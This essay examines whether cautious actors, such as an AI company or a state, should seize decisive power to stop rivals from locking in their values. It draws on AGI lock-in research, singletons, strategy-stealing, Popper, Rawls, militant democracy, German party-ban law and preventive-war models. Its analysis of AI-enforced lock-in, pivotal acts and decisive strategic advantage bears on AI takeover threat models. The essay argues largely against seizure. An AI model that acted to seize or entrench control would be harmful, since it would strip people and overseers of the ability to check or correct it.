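# Must cautious actors seize power first to keep the future open?

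## What does the selection argument say, and what could it ask of cautious actors?

Some people, companies and states want humanity to keep its largest choices open until it understands them better, so they hold back from using power to settle those choices. According to the selection argument, rivals without such doubts will then shape the long-term future, simply because they tried to take control of it. The argument appears mostly in writing on advanced AI and the very long run, and it can lead to the drastic conclusion that anyone who wants to keep the future open should take power first.

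Suppose two companies are each close to building AI systems that outperform people at almost any mental work. The directors of one suspect that some of their own moral views are wrong, as many confident views of two centuries ago were. They want questions such as who should govern, and what makes a life go well, to stay open for later generations. Their company is a *cautious actor*. The founder of the other company has a settled picture of the good society and, if able to, would build it in a form that nobody could undo. The founder's willingness to decide once for everybody makes that company a *value-confident actor*, even if the founder is neither cruel nor mistaken.

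The cautious directors hope to preserve *option value*, the value of being able to choose later, when one knows more. For example, a couple unsure about moving abroad may rent out their house at a low price rather than sell it, because a sale is hard to undo. For a civilisation, the threat to option value is *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can change the prevailing values, rulers or institutions, at least for a very long time.

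Lock-in has been hard to achieve so far because rulers die, officials have their own aims, and doctrines shift as each generation retells them. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these sources of change. An institution could store a detailed specification of its goals in many places and use digital error correction to keep it intact for millions of years. AI systems would do the officials' work, and the institution could start a fresh copy of an original system whenever it suspected that the working ones had drifted. If it also had unchallenged military and economic power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and they say little about whether anyone would choose it. They add that liberal democracy may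 itself need some of this stability to last.

An actor that wanted to lock in its values against opposition would probably need a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a demanding definition, under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and stay in that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that powerful AI would give anyone such a lead. The holder would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory attack to a level it could tolerate, and several difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once.

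A lead of that sort could let its holder form a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005) explains in *What is a Singleton?* that such an agency can block any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone had reason to enforce on everyone else. A singleton therefore need not be a tyranny or mean lock-in, since a democratic one could keep revising its decisions.

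The study of war also distinguishes preemptive from preventive force. Preemptive force answers an attack that is about to happen, as when a state strikes an army massing on its border. Preventive force answers a threat that the attacker expects later, as when a state bombs a laboratory that might produce a weapon in ten years. *Protective preemption* means taking decisive power before a rival can, with the stated aim of keeping the future open. Despite its name, it is mostly prevention, because the rival's lock-in is still a forecast. Other governments make forecasts too, and Patell and Guest describe how adversaries of the United States might attack to stop the development of American AI, accepting some risk of nuclear war, because they feared it would threaten their survival. They might do so even if a decisive advantage turned out to be technically impossible.

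### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the selection argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition for influence over the long-term future favours actors who do not hold back.
2. Those actors include value-confident ones, who will lock in their values if they win.
3. So if cautious actors hold back, somebody else's values will probably become permanent.

The first premise, for short, is that restraint loses. Suppose it is true. The conclusion still recommends nothing in particular. A doctor who knows that an untreated infection will kill the patient has not yet shown that the leg must come off. To get from "restraint loses" to "seize power", a cautious actor needs three more premises:

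4. An attempt to seize decisive power would succeed.
5. Nothing milder would keep the future open.
6. Having seized power, the cautious actor would in fact keep the future open.

If premise 4 is false, the cautious company tries to seize power and fails, and it may start a war or give its rival an excuse to act. If premise 5 is false, the seizure was unnecessary. If premise 6 is false, the directors have only changed who locks in the future. The claim that cautious actors "must" seize power also needs a moral premise, that the goal justifies what a seizure does to the people subjected to it.

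These three premises also all have to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, all three would be true about one time in three. A defender of seizure can fairly reply that it needs only better odds than the milder courses, not certainty. But then we have to compare seizure with those courses, and the claim that restraint loses settles only the prospects of doing nothing.

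### Why restraint might lose

An early version of the first premise appears in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom imagines a population of digital minds that can copy themselves. Some keep their humour, friendships and hobbies. Others hand over every function to whichever specialised module performs it most efficiently, until perhaps nothing conscious remains. If more efficient minds multiply faster, the second group takes over even if it starts as a small minority. This would be a disaster even if the first group survived in full numbers, because its share of the world's resources could still shrink towards nothing. Bostrom does not predict this outcome, but argues that if such efficiency is an advantage in the future, voluntary restraint by some will not change the eventual outcome.

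The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same worry in "Can goodness compete?", a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, and tried to isolate its hardest form. He granted that machines will eventually outcompete human workers. Human values could still survive, because people can have others do work that serves those values, as when a parent hires a guard to protect a child. He also set aside the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He then asked whether having good values is itself a competitive disadvantage.

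One reason to think they carry none is the *strategy-stealing assumption*. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano formulated it as the claim that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Carlsmith illustrated this with a contest between a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The utilitarian can copy every move its opponent makes, gathering the same resources, and diverge only when the time comes to spend them.

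A cautious company can hold back in two ways. It can decline to compete for influence, or it can compete as hard as anyone but decline to make anything permanent. If strategy-stealing works, only the first kind of restraint makes it lose power along the way, because a company practicing the second can grow as fast as its rival and let a later generation decide what the growth is for.

Carlsmith thought the assumption may well fail, for several reasons. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which matters to them but not to their opponents. They may have frail biological humans to protect. They may spend resources on keeping their values from drifting while others let theirs drift, and some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. The reason closest to the selection argument is that incautious agents, who do not stop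 to reflect, may gain an edge over those who do, even while making mistakes by their own standards. How much such an edge would matter is open to dispute. Christiano allowed that AI systems might care more about the long term than people do, but expected this to give them only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied in the comments on Christiano's post that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

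Carlsmith distinguished these failures from ordinary wasteful races. In an arms race, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. In a race to settle space, every party might use up resources to move faster when it would rather have kept them. In both cases, some available agreement would leave every party better off, so they all have a reason to want it. The remedy is to coordinate through commitments the parties can trust, though that is hard to do.

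His example of the other problem was "locusts", agents that value nothing except growing and consuming as fast as possible. (He came to regret the label, which makes the agents sound like vermin.) A locust reaching a new galaxy might burn all of it to arrive at the next one slightly sooner. A paperclip maximiser would gladly sign a treaty against burning galaxies, because it wants to turn them into paperclips. The locust has no reason to sign, because it wants to burn them. Since coordination can't work with such agents, the only remedies are to stop them from arising or from growing powerful.

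Ordinary value-confident actors, such as the founder with the blueprint for an ideal society, differ from the locusts in that they want resources for a purpose, dislike waste, and might prefer a secure share of the future to a gamble on all of it. Bargaining with such a rival may fail, for instance because neither side can trust the other to keep its word, but it does not fail by definition. The locust case therefore supports the strongest form of the first premise only against an extreme kind of rival, and Carlsmith conceded that he had picked the example to make coordination impossible. He also saw some pressure on agents to become more like the locusts, since an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain by doing so.

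He concluded that the best futures would require preventing or constraining competition to a large extent, at least where locust-like values are concerned, though he was plainly uneasy about this. The constraints included bans on creating certain kinds of agent and enforced limits on military build-up, technological progress, reproduction and settlement in space. He compared them to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warned that people who call for control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may get a totalitarian or merely stagnant one instead. He also didn't assume that a world of locusts would be worthless, since they would still need intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with intelligence.

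The AI researcher Beren Millidge challenges the first premise more directly in a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. Millidge points out that harsh competition produced human kindness and fairness, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Competition also need not end in one winner. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean and remain hugely diverse, partly because when one species does very well, all the others benefit from specialising against it. This is good evidence that selection can preserve variety, but weaker evidence that it leaves room for actors who hold back, since no plankton survives by declining to compete. Millidge also attaches conditions, including repeated dealings, gains from trade and roughly equal power, and accepts that AI systems may not meet them. The condition about power matters most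 here, because a cautious actor that made itself a singleton would destroy the balance on which this more hopeful account depends.

The first premise, that restraint loses, is contestable. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle what a cautious actor should do.

### From holding one's position to seizing control

At least five responses are open to a cautious actor. From the mildest to the strongest:

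1. **Hold one's position.** The cautious company keeps its share of money, talent and technology, and commits itself to nothing irreversible.
2. **Defend.** It also protects that share against theft, sabotage and attack, and uses force only against those who attack it.
3. **Join a coalition.** It pools strength with others who would lose from any single actor's victory.
4. **Impose a protective order.** It helps to set up rules and enforcement that stop anyone from closing off the future for everyone else, including people who never agreed to the rules.
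5. **Seize decisive control.** It gains the power to dominate all rivals and promises to use that power to keep the future open.

AI safety writers also use the term *pivotal act* for a single large action by which the first holder of powerful AI stops others from causing a catastrophe. Such an act could belong to either of the last two responses, depending on what the holder does afterwards.

Whether holding and defending are enough depends largely on whether it is easier to guard resources than to take them. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts entirely would therefore lose roughly a fifth of the future's expected value. This is one person's guess about technology nobody has, but it shows how much the case for stronger measures can depend on the balance between attack and defence.

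Humane actors could fare better in coalitions than as lone competitors. Bostrom notes that in a war for resources, each side would probably include both efficient and humane actors. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, humane members of the winning side might have their safety guaranteed for good. He regards this as a wasteful and risky way to reach a result that a singleton could reach directly.

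Cautious actors who impose the protective order give up their restraint towards others. A familiar defence of doing so is Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, that unlimited tolerance destroys itself. Critics often worry about what William MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, that keeping the future open may require fixing some things permanently. The order could be fairly light. For most activities that threaten humane ways of life, Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to outright bans, and he would leave harmless competitors alone. But he insists that the order would have to cover the whole world, because a single country that taxed its most ruthlessly efficient firms would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would start again between countries.

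Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can do this does not imply that one cautious actor must become the singleton, though it is easy to read it as an argument for seizure. The singletons he would accept include a stable alliance of leading powers and a democratic world government, and he thinks one could emerge gradually through international initiatives. In the 2005 note he warns against trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power. He adds that when a single state goes bad, other states can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, but a world under one bad authority has none of those correctives.

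Wei Dai described the same choice in 2019, in another comment on Christiano's post. Dai wrote that if strategy-stealing is a lost cause, it would make more sense to work on something else, such as gaining enough of an advantage to take over the world or getting the world's governments to coordinate. Both options address the worry that restraint loses, but only the first is a seizure of power. To prefer it, a cautious actor has to believe that a takeover would succeed and that coordination would fail.

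## Does the paradox of tolerance justify acting first?

Many democracies claim a right to restrict groups that would abolish democracy. The usual philosophical justification is Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance. A cautious actor could argue that if a tolerant society may be intolerant to defend itself, then perhaps people who want an open future may take control to keep it open. Whether Popper's argument supports this depends on the conditions he and later writers set for using force, and on whom they trusted to use it.

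### Popper's footnote

Popper set out the paradox in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He began with an older paradox, that unlimited freedom leaves most people with very little freedom because bullies are free to enslave the meek. He argued that unlimited tolerance defeats itself in a similar way. If tolerant people will not defend their society against the intolerant, the intolerant will destroy both the society and its tolerance.

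People who quote the note often stop there. Popper went on to say that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be most unwise as long as people could counter them with argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He still wanted society to claim the right to use force, because the intolerant might refuse to argue at all. Their leaders might forbid followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols".

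In Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk complains that people who cite Popper's footnote in favour of censorship distort his thought. He is mostly right, but Popper was not consistently mild. A few lines later, Popper placed any movement preaching intolerance outside the law and wanted incitement to intolerance treated as a crime, like incitement to murder. A popular cartoon about the paradox largely paraphrases this passage, as Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* points out, so the cartoon's harshness is partly Popper's. Still, the footnote is weak support for a doctrine, because Popper barely returned to the subject.

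In the rest of the note, Popper says the paradox is easy to avoid if people demand a government that tolerates everyone willing to reciprocate and that answers to the public. In the chapter the note belongs to, he argues against asking "Who should rule?" and asks instead how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Citing the paradox as a reason to give cautious actors decisive power therefore contradicts the chapter's argument.

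Elsewhere in the book Popper approved of political violence only to overthrow a tyranny that leaves no peaceful route to reform, or to resist an attack on a democratic constitution. A company whose rival might one day lock in its own values is in neither situation, at least until the rival acts.

### Rawls and the secure constitution

Rawls (1999) treats the question more carefully in *A Theory of Justice*, a work of political philosophy first published in 1971. He imagines an intolerant religious sect in a just society and grants that it has no right to complain if others deny it equal liberty, because people can complain only when someone violates a principle they accept themselves. But this does not give anyone else a right to suppress the sect, since other citizens can still object when the state takes away liberty without sufficient reason.

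Rawls argues that the tolerant may restrict the intolerant when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are at risk, because justice does not require people to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. When the constitution is secure, however, he sees no reason to restrict them. He expects fair institutions to be more stable than worried citizens assume, because people who benefit from a just constitution tend to become attached to it over time. An intolerant sect may therefore gradually become tolerant. The exception is a sect that starts out strong enough to impose its will, or grows too fast to be won over this way. Rawls calls that case a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

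A cautious actor can easily meet the requirement of sincerity, but the requirement of reason is harder to meet. Rawls shows how demanding it is when he discusses Rousseau, who wanted to exclude religions that teach that outsiders are damned because he thought believers could not live in peace with people they thought God hated. Rawls answers that experience did not bear this out, and that a plausible psychological argument is not enough to justify abandoning toleration. The forecast that a value-confident actor will lock in its values if it wins is a similar argument. It may be right, but nobody has experience of a permanent, AI-enforced lock-in to check it against.

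Rawls also holds that the tolerant may not suppress anyone's liberties, even those of the intolerant, merely to give others greater liberty. Many advocates of protective preemption would find this restriction harder to accept, because it rules out the natural defence of a seizure on grounds of option value. That defence is that people alive now lose control for a while so that vastly more people later gain choices. Somebody who judges acts only by their consequences will reject Rawls's rule, but they must then defend seizure by its consequences and can no longer appeal to his account of toleration.

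His optimism is also limited to citizens of a well-ordered society, a description that fits rival AI companies and nuclear-armed states poorly. Outside such a society, a cautious actor has less reason to trust that intolerance will soften, and it has no shared constitution to act under.

### Militant democracy

The lawyer Karl Loewenstein, who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, coined the term *militant democracy* in two 1937 articles titled "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights". The term means a democracy's use of legal restrictions against groups that seek to abolish it. Loewenstein saw fascism less as a set of ideas than as a technique for winning power by exploiting the freedoms of speech, assembly and election that democrats felt obliged to extend to everybody. He catalogued the laws European democracies had passed in response, including bans on party militias and political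 uniforms, and urged other countries to copy them.

Loewenstein wrote that democrats should try to rescue democracy even if that meant violating its fundamental principles, and he thought suspending basic rights could be justified. His argument gives a cautious actor more support for seizing power than Popper's or Rawls's does. But he was writing for governments already in office, and he wanted them to suspend rights only temporarily.

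The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had argued the opposite in his 1932 essay "Defence of Democracy", written as Germany's Weimar Republic was collapsing. He argued that a democracy that resists the will of the majority, and even uses force to do it, has already stopped being a democracy. He warned democrats against using dictatorship to save democracy. They should stay loyal to their flag while the ship sinks, he wrote, and take down with them only the hope that the ideal of freedom will revive. Kelsen later allowed that a democratic government may use force against attempts to overthrow it by force, but he did not accept defending democracy against the people themselves.

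A defender of seizure should challenge Kelsen's hope that democracy would revive. The Nazi regime fell after twelve years because foreign armies defeated it. If a single actor locked in its values across the whole world, with the AI-run enforcement that Finnveden and colleagues describe, no outside power would be left to restore democracy. That is a strong reason to accept more risk now than Kelsen would, but it does not answer his other point, that the rescuers may no longer have what they set out to save.

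A more recent defence, Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), tries to build in limits. Kirshner, a political theorist, holds that even antidemocrats have a real claim to take part in politics, so excluding them wrongs them even when it is justified. Defenders of democracy may stop them from violating other people's rights to participate, but may not use the occasion to build their own ideal society. They must also take responsibility for the harm they do and for restoring ordinary politics afterwards. Kirshner worries throughout that over-eager defenders will themselves damage democracy.

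A cautious actor could sincerely accept all of these limits. The German record shows what it takes to hold a defender to them when sincerity is lacking.

### How German courts ban a party

West Germany's founders wrote militant democracy into the Basic Law, the 1949 constitution, along with a clause that protects a few principles from amendment. Article 21 allows the Federal Constitutional Court to outlaw a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the states) or the federal government can apply for a ban, but only the court can impose one, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) explains. At least six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree.

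The court has banned two parties. In 1952 it banned the Socialist Reich Party, which was led by former Nazis and had won 11% of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony the year before. The judges found that it resembled Hitler's party in its programme, methods and leading members. In 1956 they banned the Communist Party, which had won only 2.2% in the previous federal election. Holding communist opinions was not enough for a ban, and the judges required proof of an actively aggressive stance towards the constitutional order. But they held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

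The court abandoned that last position in 2017, when the Bundesrat asked it to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). The judges found that the party was working systematically towards an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and that this goal violated human dignity and democracy. They still refused the ban, because a ban now required concrete and weighty signs that success was at least possible, a test German lawyers call *potentiality*, and the NPD no longer held a seat in any state parliament. The test is not especially demanding, since it requires neither imminent danger nor probable success.

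Parliament responded by creating a milder sanction for parties that have such aims but are too weak to ban. In 2024 the court used it to exclude the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, from public funding for six years.

Nobody doubts that the Alternative for Germany (AfD) is strong enough. The dispute is over whether there is enough proof against the party and whether acting against it now would be prudent. The AfD won a landslide in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, but not an absolute majority, according to *AfD wins state election in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). Its candidate for state premier faces a vote in parliament on 8 December. The domestic intelligence service classified the whole party as right-wing extremist in May 2025. The AfD sued, and in February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne largely granted its request for interim relief. The main hearing is due to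 begin in March 2027, Pforzheimer-Zeitung reports.

As of 6 December 2026, none of the three bodies had applied to ban the AfD. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, wants to defeat the party by governing well. Gordon Schnieder, who chairs the conference of state premiers, supports a working group to assess the evidence, and the premiers meet on 10 December. Saxony's interior minister, Armin Schuster, doubts that such a group would be useful and warns that a ban has to meet far stricter requirements than the classification now before the Cologne court, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot*. Two supporters of proceedings, the defence minister Boris Pistorius and the state premier Cem Özdemir, do not expect a ban on the whole party, as n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reported. In a May 2026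 poll that Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites, 47% opposed a ban and 38% favoured one.

Meanwhile officials have taken smaller precautions that don't ban a party or take away anyone's vote. Germany's interior ministers used to decide everything unanimously, which would have given an AfD minister a veto. They can now act with 13 of the 16 states in favour. The Bundestag has also passed a bill that would let the security services restrict cooperation with a state if sharing information would seriously harm overriding security interests.

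### What a seizure of power leaves out

The paradox of tolerance implicitly relies on four features of German practice: a lawful authority is already in place, it acts against an identified offender, the measure is limited and open to review, and the public can remove the enforcer. How many of these would remain if the cautious company from the earlier example took decisive power over everyone?

**Lawful authority.** The Constitutional Court existed before the cases it hears, and it draws its powers from a constitution that binds both sides. The company has no comparable authority, and a government has it at home but not over foreigners. The company doesn't need public office to guard its models against theft and its staff against attack, but that right to protect itself doesn't support governing everybody else. A treaty organisation could acquire authority over its members, but it would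 then be a coalition or a protective order that others had agreed to.

**An identified offender.** This feature can be partly present. The founder with a blueprint for the ideal society may have published it, and outsiders may be able to see the means of imposing it being built. But Rawls allowed limits only on the liberty of the intolerant, and a seizure of power would also take independence from other cautious companies and from billions of people who threatened no one. In some versions of the selection argument, there is no identified offender, only a prediction that someone without scruples will win.

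**The measures are limited and reviewable.** After a party ban, former members can still vote and join another party. The funding exclusion expires after six years. The accused party sometimes wins, as the NPD did in 2017. Decisive power over all rivals has no such limits, because if a court could overrule the holder and enforce its ruling, the power would not be decisive. A narrower act, such as disabling one dangerous system, could be much more limited and reviewable, provided that whoever did it then gave up the means of doing it again.

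**A removable enforcer.** German governments can lose elections, and constitutional judges serve a single term of twelve years. In 2003 the court also stopped the first attempt to ban the NPD, because enough judges thought that government informants in the party's leadership had tainted the proceedings. Under the definition Patell and Guest use, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage stays in position indefinitely. The directors may sincerely promise to step down, but nobody could make them. Of the four features, this is the worst to lose, because Popper's own solution to the paradox was a government under public control.

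So at most one of the four holds, and only in part. The paradox gives a cautious actor good grounds to defend itself, alone or with others, and to support restrictions on a rival that turns to force. But the actor cannot cite Popper or Rawls to justify making itself an authority that nobody can check.

### Waiting too long

The best reply is that these safeguards depend on a working political system, and people who insist on them may wait until it has stopped working. Weimar is the standard example. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and within two months parliament had given his government the power to make laws without it. A court applying the potentiality test in 1928 might well have found the party too weak to ban. Four years later, a ban would have outlawed the choice of more than a third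 of voters. A ban may have been both justified and practical for only a very short time.

Herbert Marcuse (1965) concluded in *Repressive Tolerance* that society should have withdrawn tolerance when the future Nazi leaders began their campaign, which might have averted Auschwitz and the world war. In Germany, at least 1,051 jurists have made a similar argument in an open letter calling for immediate ban proceedings against the AfD under the slogan "act before it is too late", according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). With advanced AI, there could be even less time to act if a technical lead gave a group in months the power that the Nazis took years of elections to gain. Such a group would be an example of the fast-growing sect for which Rawls admitted he had no philosophical answer.

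The reply is a good argument for acting on less proof, and courts already accept some of it. In 2003, when the European Court of Human Rights upheld Turkey's dissolution of the Islamist Welfare Party, it agreed that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans. But the court was relaxing the standard of proof for a state that still had to defend its decision before judges. Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence and making more mistakes, so being able to reverse them matters more. Marcuse wanted to withdraw tolerance from movements of the right, while extending it to those of the left, and to do so at the stage of speech and print. The danger is that there is so little conduct to judge at that stage that nearly everything depends on the politics of whoever is judging.

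Weimar Germany is weaker support for a seizure of power than it seems, because its officials already had legal tools to use against the Nazis. They banned the Nazi party after its failed coup in 1923 but let it re-form in 1925. In April 1932 the government banned the SA, the party's paramilitary force, but a new government lifted the ban two months later. Conservative politicians then helped Hitler into office because they expected to control him. The use of emergency powers also weakened the republic. In July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used them to depose the Social Democrat-led government of Prussia, by far the largest German state, on the grounds that it could not keep order. This removed one of the republic's main strongholds six months before Hitler took office.

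People also remember Weimar because the alarm proved right. In the late 1960s the far-right NPD entered seven West German state parliaments within about two years, and the federal government considered applying for a ban but did not apply. The party won 4.3% in the 1969 federal election, just under the threshold for seats, and 0.6% in 1972. An observer in 1968 with Weimar in mind would have had respectable reasons to act first but would have been wrong to do so. Two cases cannot show how often such alarms are false, but they show that a true alarm and a false one can look similar at the time.

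If no lawful authority could act in time, whatever standard of proof it used, an actor can no longer rely on the paradox of tolerance to justify acting first. The actor's claim is closer to that of a state that goes to war because it expects an attack, and it requires an estimate of the harm that waiting would cause.

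## When does waiting cost more than striking first?

Political scientists have a standard explanation of why a state might attack a rival that has not attacked it. War is destructive, so two states that want the same territory could both do better by dividing it roughly according to their chances of winning. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argued that rational leaders miss such deals for essentially two reasons. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have a motive to bluff. Or the two sides may agree about everything and still be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, which is called a *commitment problem*.

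Preventive war comes from the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger would promise to limit its later demands if that would stop its neighbour attacking now. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and nobody can make it keep its promise. The neighbour knows this, so it compares fighting now with the peace its rival will offer later.

### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states bargain each year, forever, over how to divide that year's benefits, which are worth 1. Both value next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10 if d = 0.9. A war ends the bargaining, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. The declining state would win a war this year with probability p1, but in any later year its probability of winning falls to p2. Fighting reduces its payoff by c, once.

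If it fights now, it can expect p1/(1 − d) − c. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is everything, worth 1. From next year the rival will offer just enough to stop it fighting, which is whatever a war would then bring it, p2/(1 − d) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p2/(1 − d) − c). Comparing the two and rearranging, the declining side fights when

p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d)(1 + c(1 − d)).

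Fearon states the condition in terms of the rising side's chances, and it is the same condition once those are converted.

With d = 0.9, c = 1 and p1 = 0.7, fighting now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to the declining side. If its chance of winning will drop to 0.5, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 4.6, so it fights. If its chance will drop only to 0.68, waiting can be worth 6.22, so a peaceful deal is possible. In the formula, the left side is 0.25 in the first case and 0.088 in the second, and the right side is 0.11 in both. The break-even value of p2 is about 0.656, so a loss of less than five percentage points is enough to cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

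Raising the cost of war has little effect. Increasing c from 1 to 3 only moves the break-even value to about 0.633. War would harm the declining side just as much next year, and the rising side, which sets the terms in this model, takes advantage of that.

Powell (2006) analyses a version in which the declining side makes the offers and war permanently destroys a share k of the prize. If both sides are very patient, the declining side fights when (p1 − p2)(1 − k) > k, where p1 is its chance of winning now and p2 is its chance later. Its chance of winning therefore has to fall by more than 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize, and no fall is large enough if war destroys half.

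The difference matters a lot to people who care about the very long run, because they hardly discount the future. As d approaches 1 in Fearon's model, one-time damage becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits, and almost any expected loss of power becomes a reason to fight. Patience has no such effect in Powell's version, because the damage lasts as long as the benefits do. An actor who would accept a terrible year in exchange for a good million years is assuming that the damage won't last. A war that killed much of humanity, or left behind a world government built for war, might do lasting damage.

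Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. His example is the war for Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the United States, which relied on imported oil. The rival does not have to be malicious, or even misunderstood, to cause this fear. The cautious company in the earlier example could know the founder's intentions perfectly and still be afraid, since peace might be permanently on the founder's terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence.

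The model also includes ways to avoid war. A rising state can hand over or limit some of the sources of its new strength, and may want to because doing so could prevent an attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let others make matching gains, as an example of this. The declining state doesn't need to fight now if it can convince others that it will fight later rather than accept worse terms.

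Fearon doesn't think preventive logic usually causes wars on its own. In 1914 German leaders' fear of growing Russian power made them more willing to risk war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

### A test for seizing power

Fearon's states want the largest share they can get, but a cautious actor wants the future to stay open, so its decision depends on different quantities. Let an open future have a value of 1 and a hostile lock-in a value of 0. If w is the probability that restraint ends in hostile lock-in, the expected value of restraint is 1 − w.

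Now suppose the actor tries to seize power and succeeds with probability s. With probability h it then keeps the future open. Otherwise it ends up running a closed but benign order, worth b. A failed attempt is worth 0. Seizure beats restraint when

s(h + (1 − h)b) > 1 − w.

With purely illustrative values of w = 0.6, s = 0.7 and b = 0.2, restraint is worth 0.40. If h is 0.5, seizure is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, slightly more than restraint. If h is 0.4, seizure is worth 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.364, which is less. The two options are equal when h is about 0.46, but nobody can estimate their own future trustworthiness that precisely. The natural evidence on h is what earlier rulers did after promising to give power back. The value of s depends partly on how rivals react to a planned seizure.

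Both sides can dispute the values set to zero. A defender of seizure might say that a failed attempt could leave things as they were. If it did, seizure would be worth 0.484 even with h at 0.4, which is better than waiting. That seems optimistic about rivals who have survived an attempt to dominate them, but zero may be too pessimistic.

The zero for the rival's lock-in is harder for the cautious actor to justify, because an actor that doubts its own values has no obvious reason to rate its own closed order at 0.2 and its rival's at zero. If both are worth 0.2, the value of restraint rises to 0.52, and h has to exceed about 0.68 for seizure to be the better choice. Some rivals would be much worse, and a cautious actor can recognise a would-be tyrant without being sure of its own moral views. But the more its case for seizure depends on the gap between its own rule and its rival's, the more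 it is reasoning like a value-confident actor.

The test also compares only two options, restraint and seizure. Suppose an actor could join a coalition that would cut the chance of hostile lock-in from 0.6 to 0.5. Joining would be worth 0.50, compared with 0.40 for restraint and 0.42 for seizure. If forming the coalition carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, joining would still be worth 0.45. With these numbers, any harmless measure that brings w below 0.58 is better than seizure.

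An actor that waits can also learn more before deciding whether to seize power. Suppose that in a year it will know for certain whether hostile lock-in is coming, but that a seizure would by then succeed only 30% of the time. If it waits and seizes power only if lock-in is coming, then with h at 0.5 waiting is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.51. This again beats seizing now, even though delay has more than halved the chance of success. Certainty is far too generous an assumption, and a false alarm would lead to a needless seizure. Still, learning has some value, which Fearon's model leaves out by design, since both sides know everything from the start. Anyone who says "now or never" has to show that a later seizure would have almost no chance of success, or that they would learn almost nothing from the warning signs.

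None of this arithmetic supplies the moral premise that a seizure also needs.

### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Officials in Washington knew the monopoly would end. This period is the closest historical parallel to the selection argument, because the leading power saw itself as a protector of freedom and expected its rival to impose its own system wherever it could.

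The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued between 1945 and 1948 that the United States and its allies should not wait. He thought that only a world authority with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent a nuclear war. He wanted the allies to form the core of one and press the Soviet Union to join, under threat of war if necessary. Scholars still dispute whether he advocated preventive war or only a threat that he expected to work. In a 1959 BBC interview, he accepted that he had favoured preventive war. He said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

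Russell's position is an almost pure example of protective preemption. He didn't think American rule would be especially good, but he thought a world authority under American leadership could improve over time, and that a nuclear war or a Soviet victory would be much worse.

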